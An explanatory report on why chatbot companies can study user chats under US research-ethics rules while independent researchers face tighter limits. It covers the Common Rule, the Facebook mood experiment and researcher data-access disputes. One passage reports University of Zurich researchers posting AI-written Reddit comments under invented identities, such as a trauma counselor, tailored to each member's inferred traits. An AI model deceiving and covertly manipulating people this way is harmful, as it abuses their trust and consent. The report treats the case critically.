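# Why companies can analyze user chats freely while independent safety researchers face stricter limits

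## Why ethics review binds universities and not most companies

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), store their users' conversations and can study them. In the United States, they can do so largely because users accept the terms of service, a contract that, together with the privacy policy, sets out what the company may do with chats. Independent researchers, who study a company's product without working for the company or taking direction from it, have no such contract with users and no copy of the conversations. Research ethics rules, the company's control of the data, and privacy law all restrict their access to the chats. How much each one restricts access matters for safety, because some harms appear only when many people use a chatbot in earnest, and the evidence of those harms is in the chats.

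Suppose an employee of a chatbot company and a university professor both want to study how the chatbot responded in the same 10,000 chats with users who mentioned self-harm. The employee needs database access and perhaps a manager's approval, and may be able to start the same day. The professor has to persuade the company to share the chats and, before opening the file, ask a university office whether the study needs ethics approval.

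A chat log is the stored text of a user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Companies usually also hold other data, such as the time of each message, the model version and any rating the user gave. The text alone tends to reveal more than a search history does. Someone who searches for "divorce lawyer fees" discloses an interest in divorce. In a chat, the same person may explain what went wrong in the marriage, name the children and paste in a spouse's email to get help with a reply, and the chatbot's follow-up questions may draw out more. Much of that detail concerns people who never used the chatbot. A company employee and a university professor would both be reading this kind of material, so the sensitivity of the data cannot explain why the law treats them differently.

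### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

This difference comes from the history of medical research. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began to record the course of untreated syphilis in Black men. The study included 600 men, 399 of whom had syphilis, according to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. Researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", did not obtain their informed consent, and did not offer them penicillin even after it became the treatment of choice in the 1940s. The study ended only in 1972, after an Associated Press story exposed it and a government panel judged it "ethically unjustified".

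Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, and the CDC's *Effects on Research* describes what followed. The act created a national commission to identify principles for research on people. Researchers funded by the federal health department now had to obtain voluntary consent and submit their plans to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve research on people or declare it exempt. The commission's Belmont Report appeared in 1979 and set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice in who bears the burdens of research. In 1991, sixteen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared policy, so it is called the Common Rule. The agencies revised it in 2017, and the revision, usually called the 2018 Common Rule, has governed new studies since January 2019.

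The commission's general rule in *The Belmont Report* was that an activity with "any element of research" should undergo review. Under that rule, a chatbot company's study of its users would need review just as a professor's would. The regulation that Congress and the agencies created is narrower, and whether it applies depends on who funds the research.

### Whom the rule reaches

The Common Rule applies to research on people that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The current text, published in the government's online eCFR as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), does not distinguish between universities and companies and defines an "institution" as "any public or private entity". A chatbot company that studied its users with a federal research grant would need IRB approval on the same terms as a university. Companies that fund such studies themselves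 have no federal duty under the rule, whereas research universities depend heavily on federal grants.

An institution that takes federal money for nonexempt research on people must file an assurance, a written promise to comply with the rule. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) enforces the rule within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It counted 12,533 active assurances in February 2025, according to *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, its statement justifying changes to the assurance form.

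One of those changes affects professors who have no grant. The form has traditionally let a US institution tick a box to place all its nonexempt research on people under the Common Rule, whoever funded it. Kelly (2024), a compliance analyst at OHRP, explained in *The Implications of "checking the box" on Your Federalwide Assurance* that ticking it gave the office power to investigate studies without federal health funding, often to the institution's surprise. OHRP planned to remove the box and, in its *February/March Newsletter* (2026), scheduled the software work for March 2026.

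Unticking the box would probably bring professors little relief, because a university can keep the same requirement as internal policy. The only certain change is that studies without federal funding would lose federal oversight. A professor without a federal grant therefore usually has to consult an IRB because the employer requires it. Kelly also warned that some states regulate research outside the Common Rule, and a member of the public who commented on OHRP's proposal named Virginia as a state where unticking the box would change which protections apply.

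### How a review board decides

*Coded Private Information or Biospecimens Used in Research* (2018), HHS's guidance on data with names replaced by codes, recommends asking, in order, whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether it is exempt. If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the rule does not apply to the study. Consent becomes an issue mainly for studies that remain after all three questions.

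The rule defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation count if they have that aim. Two people can therefore run the same query on the same chats while only one of them does research. For example, an analyst may want to know why users abandon a new feature in one product, while a scientist studying whether long conversations deepen loneliness wants an answer that also applies to other products. Safety work often has both aims, and the definition includes no test for separating them.

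The definition of research explicitly excludes some activities. Journalism that focuses on the specific people it describes is excluded, so a reporter can write about a family's chat logs without going to an IRB. Public health surveillance is also excluded if a public health authority conducts, orders or authorizes it. Such surveillance includes spotting "increases in injuries from using consumer products". A health agency could arguably rely on that wording if it ordered the monitoring of chatbot harms, and the people doing the monitoring would then not need IRB review.

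A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher either gets information "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and uses it, or "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information". Information is private if, for example, a person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it "will not be made public". Most chats meet that description. Private information is identifiable if the person's identity "is or may readily be ascertained" by the researcher, as when a name is attached. If a user names their sister and describes her breakdown, she can be a human subject too, even though she never used the chatbot.

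HHS does not consider a study of coded data to involve human subjects if the researchers cannot readily learn who the people are. One way to meet this condition is for the researchers and whoever holds the key to the codes to agree that the researchers will never receive the key while the people are alive. No IRB has to approve the agreement. With chats, the company would replace each account name with a random number, keep the table that links the two, and sign such an agreement with the professor. The professor's study could then fall outside the Common Rule.

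This arrangement suits chats less well than blood samples. Replacing the account name with a number doesn't remove the signature at the bottom of a pasted letter, or an employer, a small town and a rare illness that together identify one person. De-identified data, from which names and other direct identifiers have been removed, may still allow re-identification, and those identifiers are hard to remove from free text. In HHS's view, a researcher who unexpectedly recognizes someone in a coded file is from then on doing human subjects research, which needs IRB review unless an exemption applies. The meaning of "identifiable" may also change, since the rule requires federal agencies to reexamine it at least every four years in consultation with experts on re-identification.

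A study that involves human subjects may still be exempt from most of the rule's requirements. The most relevant exemption here is for secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. Identifiable information qualifies if it is publicly available, such as a chat dataset posted openly online. It also qualifies if the researcher records it so that the subjects' identities are not readily apparent, does not contact them and will not re-identify them. A professor who reads raw chats on a secure computer and records only a tally of topics could qualify this way. The exemption remains available under the extra federal protections for children, so the professor could also study teenagers' chats, but a survey of the same teenagers could not use the separate exemption for surveys.

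Studies that are not exempt require informed consent from each person by default, but an IRB can waive this requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it can do so if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research is impracticable without the waiver. Under the regulation, a researcher who wants identifiable data must also show that the work could not practicably proceed with anything less, and subjects should receive further information afterwards where appropriate. Impracticability is fairly easy to argue when the subjects are 10,000 strangers whom only the company can contact. It is harder to show that the risk is minimal, which means that any harm is no more likely or greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life. If chats about self-harm leaked, someone could lose a job or a relationship.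 A board would want to know who can open the file, where it is stored and when the researcher will delete it.

Users' agreement to the terms of service would hardly count as informed consent under the rule. Informed consent must open with a concise account of the key information, must state that refusal carries no penalty or loss of benefits, and may not make the subject waive legal rights. Terms that people must accept to use a product fail the second requirement, because refusing means losing access. The rule does permit "broad consent", a general permission for future studies of stored data, but if a person refuses it, an IRB can no longer waive consent for the use of that person's identifiable data.

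### How much of the barrier is the IRB?

The regulation gives only modest support to the common explanation that outsiders study so few chats because of IRBs. A researcher with a properly de-identified file will probably submit a form, wait, and receive a letter stating that the study has no human subjects or is exempt. The full board, which has at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone unaffiliated with the university, need not meet. Even a nonexempt study with minimal risk may qualify for expedited review, in which a single experienced member can approve the plan but cannot reject it.

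The form and the wait still burden researchers. OHRP recommends that researchers not decide for themselves whether the rule covers a study of coded data, so even a study outside the rule normally passes through a university office. Universities may also be stricter than the regulation, and a cautious office may hesitate over free text because nobody can guarantee that it contains no identifying details. OHRP reviewed the emails it received between 2020 and 2024 and found that "When is IRB approval required?" was a common question, which suggests that uncertainty about the rule slows people down in addition to the rule itself. But no IRB can make a company hand over its chats, so an exemption doesn't help a professor who can't get the data.

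### Five people and the same 10,000 chats

A product analyst at a chatbot company might want to know whether the chatbot shows a crisis hotline often enough. The Common Rule doesn't cover her work, for two reasons that would each be enough alone. The work concerns one product and isn't meant to contribute to general knowledge, and no federal agency funds it. She is limited instead by the company's own policy and by privacy law.

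Suppose a research scientist at a chatbot company wants to publish a paper on how people talk to chatbots about self-harm. The study is research, and it involves human subjects because the company can link the chats to accounts. If a federal grant funded it, federal rules on exemption and consent would apply. But if the company pays for the study itself, the scientist can seek an outside review, use an internal one or go without. Facebook was in this position when it published an experiment on its users' moods in 2014.

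Suppose the company gives the professor a de-identified file. If the text contains no identifying details and the company has agreed not to share the key linking the data to users, the study probably does not involve human subjects, and the university office can confirm this without a board meeting. This changes if the company scientist who prepared the file also helps interpret the results or co-authors the paper. HHS does not count merely supplying coded data as taking part in research, but it does count analysis and co-authorship, and this scientist may be able to identify the users. The study may still be exempt, but it is harder to clear than a plain transfer of data, even though collaborating with company staff is one of the likelier ways for a professor to obtain chats.

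A second professor gives up on the company and recruits 300 people willing to share their own chat logs, a method known as data donation. Because she gets the information by interacting with living individuals, her study involves human subjects even if she later removes their names. HHS leaves open the possibility of an exemption in such cases, but the main one for de-identified records requires that the researcher not contact the subjects, which is hard to reconcile with recruiting them. She will probably need IRB review and a consent form that covers the study's purpose, its risks, the handling of confidential records and any later use of the data. She asks every user for permission, yet faces more review than the professor who receives a file about people who were never asked. The extra review exists because recruitment can pressure people and promises of confidentiality can fail, but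 it burdens the one method that does not need the company's cooperation.

The last of the five works at a small nonprofit that has no IRB and takes no federal money, so the federal Common Rule does not apply to it, just as it does not apply to the company. In practice, the nonprofit is worse off than either the company or the university. It holds no chats, and it has no ethics committee whose letter it can show to a journal, a foundation or a company considering a request for data.

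The nonprofit has ways around the second problem. It can pay a commercial review board or make an arrangement with a university. OHRP provides a sample agreement that lets one institution with an assurance rely on another's IRB, and another that lets an institution extend its assurance to an outside collaborator it doesn't employ. Both require a willing partner, and the latter suits a joint project better than a nonprofit's solo investigation. If the nonprofit later accepts a federal grant for nonexempt research on people, it needs its own assurance or coverage under another institution's.

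### What funders and journals add

Federal agencies enforce the rule through their funding. In February 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, repeated that no nonexempt study on people may begin with NIH support until an IRB has approved it and the NIH has the approval date, according to the University of Iowa's *NIH Reminder of Requirement for Certification of IRB Approval* (2026). The NIH can make an award earlier but bar the researcher from starting the study on people until then. An agency can also suspend or end its support if an institution materially fails to comply.

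Journals can influence researchers whom the regulation doesn't cover, because they can apply the same condition to every author. Medical journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors expect authors to state whether a review committee assessed a study that uses data about people. Where no committee is available, authors can state instead that they followed the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics. This gives company scientists who want to publish in these journals a reason to seek review even when the law doesn't require it. It doesn't affect product analysts, who publish nothing, or companies that post their findings on their own websites instead.

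Federal ethics review requirements may soon become lighter. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would clarify its terms and expand exemptions for some low-risk research. HHS had not published a proposal by September 20, 2026, when Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, criticized the plan for weakening protections for vulnerable people. Depending on how HHS drafts them, broader exemptions could spare researchers who recruit volunteers some paperwork. They would do little for researchers waiting for a company to share user chats, since existing exemptions already cover most of what those researchers want to do with the data.

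## The Facebook mood experiment and the dispute over studying users without consent

The lack of federal ethics review for privately funded research became a public controversy in June 2014, when Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University published a paper in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They reported that Facebook had altered what 689,003 users saw to test whether emotions spread online. Facebook had not told those users. Much of the argument that followed also applies to companies that study chat logs, although studying stored chats, unlike Facebook's experiment, changes nothing for the user.

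### What Facebook changed and measured

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts, because friends usually write more than one person can read. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook made that selection less emotional for some users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments, one reducing positive posts and the other negative posts. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Each time a user in the first experiment loaded the feed, every positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. The second experiment treated negative posts the same way. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages, and direct messages were unaffected.

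Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost posts at random. The experiments needed separate control groups because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed more of a feed than hiding a tenth of the negative posts. The controls let the researchers separate the effect of seeing less emotion from the effect of seeing fewer posts.

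The researchers then analyzed what the users themselves wrote that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update, for a total of over 122 million words. Software counted the positive and negative words, and the researchers read none of the text.

| What Facebook reduced | Positive words, as a share of all words | Negative words, as a share of all words | Total words written, compared with the control group |
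|---|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | down 0.1 percentage points | up 0.04 points | 96.7% |
| Negative posts | up 0.06 points | down 0.07 points | 99.7% |

A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word in every thousand. The largest of these effects on emotional words was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. Researchers can detect a difference that small only in a very large sample. Kramer and colleagues acknowledged that the effects were small but argued that even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

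Word counts are also an indirect measure of mood, since people may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different. The paper gives only averages, so a few users, such as people with depression, may have reacted much more strongly than the rest.

### Why Cornell's board did not review the experiment

Cornell had promised the federal government that it would apply the Common Rule to all its research on people, whoever paid for it. Even without a federal grant, the need for review by Cornell's IRB therefore depended on whether Hancock and Guillory were "engaged" in research on human subjects. Under federal guidance, a university is generally engaged if its staff intervene with the subjects or obtain identifiable private information about them.

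The law professor James Grimmelmann collected the parties' statements in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), on his blog, The Laboratorium. Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently, and that Hancock and Guillory had not helped collect the data and had seen only results, not user data. The IRB concluded from this that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research" and that Cornell did not need to review the project.

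The claim of independence is doubtful because the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, although Cornell described its two researchers' early role as "initial discussions". If Hancock and Guillory helped design the experiment, Facebook was carrying out a study that was partly Cornell's. The IRB may still have read the guidance correctly, because designing a study involves no contact with users and no access to their data. Grimmelmann objected to the consequences of that reading. In The Laboratorium's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), he warned of "IRB laundering", his term for avoiding review and consent by handing part of a university's study to a company outside the rules.

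PNAS deferred to Cornell's IRB. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, told reporters that the authors had said the IRB approved the study as a "pre-existing dataset", and that she did not think PNAS should second-guess an IRB. But the IRB had decided only that it did not need to review the study, so nobody at Cornell had weighed the risks to users. Facebook had done little to assess those risks either. A former member of its data science team told *The Wall Street Journal* that no internal review board oversaw such studies at the time.

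In July 2014, PNAS published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), a formal notice of doubt about the paper. Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, that Facebook as a private company had no obligation to do so, and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using Facebook's data. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's practices "were not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and of letting participants opt out. PNAS did not retract the paper. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in published research, found the notice hard to understand because the editors seemed to fault the authors for something the journal had allowed.

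### Whether accepting the terms was consent

According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the outcry centered on complaints that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that every user accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". The version in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research", which Facebook added later. Even the later version did not describe the experiment or its risks and gave users no way to decline. Grimmelmann also objected that Facebook had included minors without asking their parents and had never told the subjects about the experiment afterwards, according to AcaWiki's summary of his 2015 article.

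Facebook had a practical reason not to ask for consent in advance, because users who know that their feed is being made gloomier may write differently. That doesn't explain why it didn't tell them afterwards. Miguel Roig, a psychologist at St. John's University, pointed out in Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* that researchers who cannot seek consent beforehand can debrief their subjects after the study. IRBs can waive consent for some low-risk studies, so Cornell's board might well have approved the experiment if asked to review it. The board could also have required Facebook to exclude minors and notify everyone else when the week-long experiment ended.

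### The Maryland argument

Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry, both then at the University of Maryland's law school, went further and argued that the experiment was illegal. They relied on a 2002 Maryland statute that requires anyone conducting research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, even where those regulations would not otherwise apply. The statute was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) advised the governor that the bill filled the gap for research without federal funding.

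In September 2014 the two professors asked Maryland's attorney general, Doug Gansler, to act against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, which had told some pairs of users that they were good matches when its algorithm predicted the opposite. They wanted a court order to stop both companies from experimenting on users without informed consent, MediaPost reported. The statute also entitles anyone to see an IRB's minutes, and Grimmelmann had requested them from both companies. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not reply, which he took as an admission that neither had an IRB. Facebook's spokesman answered that the federal and Maryland requirements "do not apply to research conducted under these circumstances", according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*.

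The dispute depends largely on whether Facebook designed the experiment to produce generalizable knowledge, which is the Common Rule's test for research and also Maryland's. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* argued that Facebook had wanted to improve its own service, and that on Grimmelmann's reading a website would need IRB review to compare two headlines. A test of two headlines on one site is not designed to produce general knowledge, which weakens the second argument. Facebook's purpose is harder to settle, because the PNAS paper presents the experiment both as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, which is a product question, and as evidence about how emotions spread among people in general.

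The attorney general's office summarizes the statute as covering research "conducted in Maryland", and a court would also have to decide whether that includes an experiment that a California company runs on users who live there.

No court settled either point. Gansler promised to review the allegations, and no enforcement action against either company became public. The attorney general can seek an injunction under the statute but may not sue if a federal agency has determined that an investigation is not warranted, according to Justia's *Maryland Health*.

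If Grimmelmann and Henry are right, the statute would also apply to a chatbot company that studied the chats of people in Maryland to publish general findings. It would probably require less of that company than it would have required of Facebook, because the 2002 advice to the governor was that the federal exemptions, including the one for secondary research, still apply in Maryland. The company would still need a reasonable process for deciding that a study is exempt. Under the federal guidance that the Maryland Attorney General quoted, investigators should not make that decision about their own work.

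### Meyer's reply

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, thought critics should have compared the experiment with what companies do all the time, which is change their products without knowing how the changes will affect users. Meyer (2015) argued in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* that a responsible company should test such changes continually. She used the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to be more suspicious of randomly assigning users to version A or B than of imposing one untested version on everybody. If Facebook had decided in 2012 to show all its users fewer positive posts, few people would have asked about consent, far more users would have been affected, and nobody would have learned what effect the change had.

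One answer is that a company usually changes its product to improve it, whereas hiding friends' good news looks like an attempt to make people sad. But some researchers at the time believed that other people's happy posts made Facebook users feel worse by comparison, in which case hiding those posts might have helped. The experiment gave evidence against that theory.

Meyer later tested whether people hold the attitude she described. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects ranging from health care to self-driving cars. Each participant typically read one short story and rated how appropriate the decision was. In one story, a hospital director wants doctors to follow precautions that prevent infections. Some participants read that the director prints the precautions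 on every doctor's badge, and others read that the director hangs them on posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigns patients to doctors using one method or the other and compares the results. Participants often rated the comparison as less appropriate than either policy alone.

Many participants who disliked the experiments complained that nobody had asked for consent. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy imposed on everyone raised the same complaint, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*. People with scientific training showed the same overall pattern. One explanation the researchers considered was that people assume experts already know what works, so an experiment looks like a needless risk.

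Other researchers disputed how general the attitude is. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn asked people about corporate experiments and found that they disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. On that account, people objected to the Facebook study because it hid happy posts, and randomization had little to do with it. Meyer's group replied with studies in which the same person rated both policies and the experiment, and many participants still rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. The attitude seems to be real in some cases, but these results don't establish that it explains the anger at Facebook. They also don't show whether people are wrong to object to experiments or wrong to accept untested policies, so someone who accepts Meyer's findings could conclude that companies should face more questions about the changes they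 impose on everyone.

Meyer and five co-authors also warned, in a July 2014 comment in *Nature* with 28 other signatories, that the reaction would push such experiments underground. Eric Meslin, a bioethicist at Indiana University who signed it, told Relias Media that punishing Facebook could make research "more secretive". This prediction is hard to test because nobody outside a company can count the studies it decided not to publish. But companies have a clear incentive to keep such results private. The public learned of the 2012 experiment only because Facebook's researchers published it more than two years later, and a company that kept similar results to itself would not have faced a journal's expression of concern or a letter to an attorney general.

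The secrecy argument applies better to chat logs than the argument about experiments does. A company that reads old chats to find out how its chatbot answered suicidal users imposes nothing new on them, so there is no untested change to compare the study with. Users can still object that strangers are reading their private conversations. That objection is equally strong whether or not the company publishes, but users are likely to raise it only if they hear about the study.

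### Boards inside companies and a bill in Congress

In 2013, before the Facebook paper appeared, University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo proposed that companies set up "consumer subject review boards". These small internal committees would have members with varied training and would apply rules fixed in advance to studies of customers. Calo presented the boards as a thought experiment and modeled them loosely on IRBs. In 2015, the Obama White House released a draft privacy bill that included a related idea, privacy review boards approved by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The bill did not become law.

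Facebook voluntarily set up a similar review process. In October 2014 it announced closer advance review for research on sensitive subjects such as emotions, research on particular groups such as people of a certain age, and work with academics. The reviewers would include senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Facebook employees later described the training and review steps in a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolving the IRB*. They argued that existing ethical guidelines do not always fit industry research and that no single model suits every company.

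A company's internal review board can stop a bad study, and it can act faster than a university's institutional review board (IRB) because its members know the product. But those members work for the company that wants the results. Unlike an IRB, the board doesn't need an outside member, and the company can change its rules or close it without anyone else's approval.

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, tried to make review compulsory in 2019 with the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act, or DETOUR Act. The bill is better known for targeting "dark patterns", designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make, but it would also have barred online services with more than 100 million users from running behavioral or psychological experiments on people without their informed consent. Those services would have needed an independent board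 to review behavioral research, including research based on users' activity or data. On that wording, a chatbot company of that size would have needed approval to study loneliness in its stored chats, even if it changed nothing about the chatbot. The bill died in committee, and Congress did not pass it when its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023.

### When a university deceived the users

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, revealed that university researchers had experimented on its members. In the 2014 case, the platform itself had run the experiment. Over several months, researchers from the University of Zurich had used accounts that posed as ordinary members to post more than a thousand AI-written comments and measure how persuasive they were. Some accounts claimed invented identities,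 including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some comments, the researchers also had an AI model infer a member's age, gender and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could target that person. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers asked neither the moderators nor the members for permission.

Unlike the Facebook experiment, this one had been reviewed by an ethics committee. In 2024, the committee at Zurich called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without doing either. The moderators also said that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

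A US institutional review board (IRB) would have had more power on both points. Under the Common Rule, an IRB can refuse to approve a study, and researchers must normally get its approval before changing an approved one. But an IRB reviews the plan it receives and seldom observes the study. It also has no duty to consult the people who run an online community. A stricter committee might have blocked the invented trauma counselor persona but still waived consent for other covert AI comments.

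Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university at first declined to block publication, saying the findings were important and the risk of harm was small. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and its ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the research began.

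## How researchers gained and lost access to social media data, 2006–2025

The University of Zurich researchers could run their experiment on Reddit without the company's help because anyone can open an account and read the replies. Answering many other questions about a platform requires records that only the company holds, such as which posts it showed to whom and which links people clicked. Companies have given such records to outsiders several times since 2006. Two early releases exposed so many people that companies had a privacy reason to refuse later requests.

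### AOL and Cambridge Analytica

In August 2006 the internet company AOL posted its customers' searches on its research website. The file held 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, made between March and May, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). AOL had replaced each account name with a number but used the same number for every query from an account, so anyone could read three months of one person's searches together.

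User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. Reporters followed those clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. Other users were easier to find because some queries contained names and Social Security numbers, as the privacy group pointed out in *AOL Releases The Unfiltered Search Histories Of 657,000-Plus Users* (2006).

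AOL had also put the file on the open web, where anyone could download it without applying for access or promising not to identify people. It took the file down within days, but others had already copied it. AOL apologized and said that a team hoping to help academics had acted without authorization. If AOL had given the file only to a few universities under contract, the searches would have been just as revealing, but far fewer people could have read them.

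In the Cambridge Analytica case, the data left Facebook through a channel the company offered to any app developer. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, set up a private company and in 2014 paid people to take a personality test through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about their users' friends if the friends' privacy settings allowed it, and Facebook later estimated that the app had reached up to 87 million people. Kogan's company broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

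Almost none of those people had consented, since the friends never saw the app. Facebook ended that kind of access in 2015 and learned of the transfer the same year. It asked the parties to certify that they had deleted the data but did not tell the users, who found out from the press in March 2018. Kogan's university had no control over what his private company did. Its ethics committee rejected his 2015 application to use such data in his academic work because it considered Facebook's approach to consent inadequate. The case is therefore weak evidence that university research is dangerous, although an academic was at the center of it.

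The scandal still changed what data academics could get. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered it to supervise outside developers more closely. Many researchers had been collecting data through the same tools as developers, application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), an audit of researchers' access to platforms, dates the tightening of APIs to 2018 and the aftermath of the scandal.

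### Social Science One

In April 2018, weeks after the story broke, Facebook agreed to a plan by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. They would lead an independent body, Social Science One, whose senior academics would be able to see what data Facebook held but would give up the right to publish research based on it. Other researchers would propose projects, charitable foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would have no veto over the results.

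The most valuable part of the offer was a dataset of web links that people had shared on Facebook, with counts of how many users saw, clicked and shared each one. Facebook had promised the data before anyone had settled how to protect the people in it. King and Persily expected the dataset to take about two months to prepare, but it took twenty. The first research teams, chosen in April 2019, received much less than they had applied for, and that August the foundations threatened to withdraw if Facebook did not deliver the data.

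The version released in February 2020 covered about 38 million links and used differential privacy, which adds random noise to published counts so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person's clicks are included. The noise also makes the data less useful for research, especially when counts are small. Suppose 30 women aged 18 to 24 clicked on a link in a given month, and the noise has a standard deviation of 40. The published figure might be 75 or minus 20, which makes it almost useless to a researcher. If the researcher adds up 400 such figures, the true total is 12,000, but the standard deviation of the noise is only 800, or about 7% of the total, because it grows with the square root of the number of figures.

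The dataset was therefore useful for studying broad patterns but poor for studying links that circulated in small groups, where a new rumor or fringe movement is likely to start. Noise also weakens measured correlations unless researchers correct for it, and King and a colleague had to develop statistical methods to do that.

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US data it had given researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose activity did not reveal a political leaning. Researchers had believed that the data covered everyone, so any study that used them to estimate what Americans saw on Facebook had described only the more political half. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed the error when he compared the dataset with a report Facebook had published on its most viewed content. Only Facebook had the original data, so he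 could not have checked the figures without that report.

### The Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University collected data on Facebook ads without depending on Facebook's agreement. In their Ad Observatory project, which began in 2020, volunteers donated data by installing a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they were seeing each one. These copies partly revealed how advertisers had chosen their audiences, which Facebook's existing public archive of political ads did not show.

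In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to stop because its terms of service ban automated data collection. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. This also cut off their access to the ad archive's API and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool they were using to study vaccine misinformation.

Facebook said it suspended the accounts to protect privacy, because the extension collected information about people who had not installed it. It also cited its obligations under the FTC's order. Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then conceded that the order had not required it to suspend the accounts.

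The concern about people who had not consented, though serious in general, was much weaker here than with Kogan's app, which had collected data about users' friends without their consent. Most of the people outside the project whose names the extension collected were advertisers, who had paid Facebook to show their messages to strangers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Facebook could have objected to specific data fields and left the project running.

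### The 2020 election studies

During this dispute, Facebook was working with another group of academics on its largest collaboration so far. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 outside researchers, who worked with the company's own scientists to study how Facebook and Instagram affected users during the 2020 US election. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They registered their analyses in advance and had final control over the papers' content, and Facebook could object only on privacy or legal grounds.

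The project also avoided the main complaint about the 2014 mood experiment, because the users whose feeds it altered had agreed to take part. For three months, one experiment replaced the algorithmic feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

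The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. The researchers had invited Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison to observe the project independently. In a commentary in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and ethical but said the project should not serve as a model for future collaborations. He described the researchers' position as "independence by permission". Only Meta's staff could work with the raw data. The academics could request any analysis they thought of, but they relied on Meta's staff to tell them what the company recorded and how its systems worked, so they could not know what they had failed to ask about.

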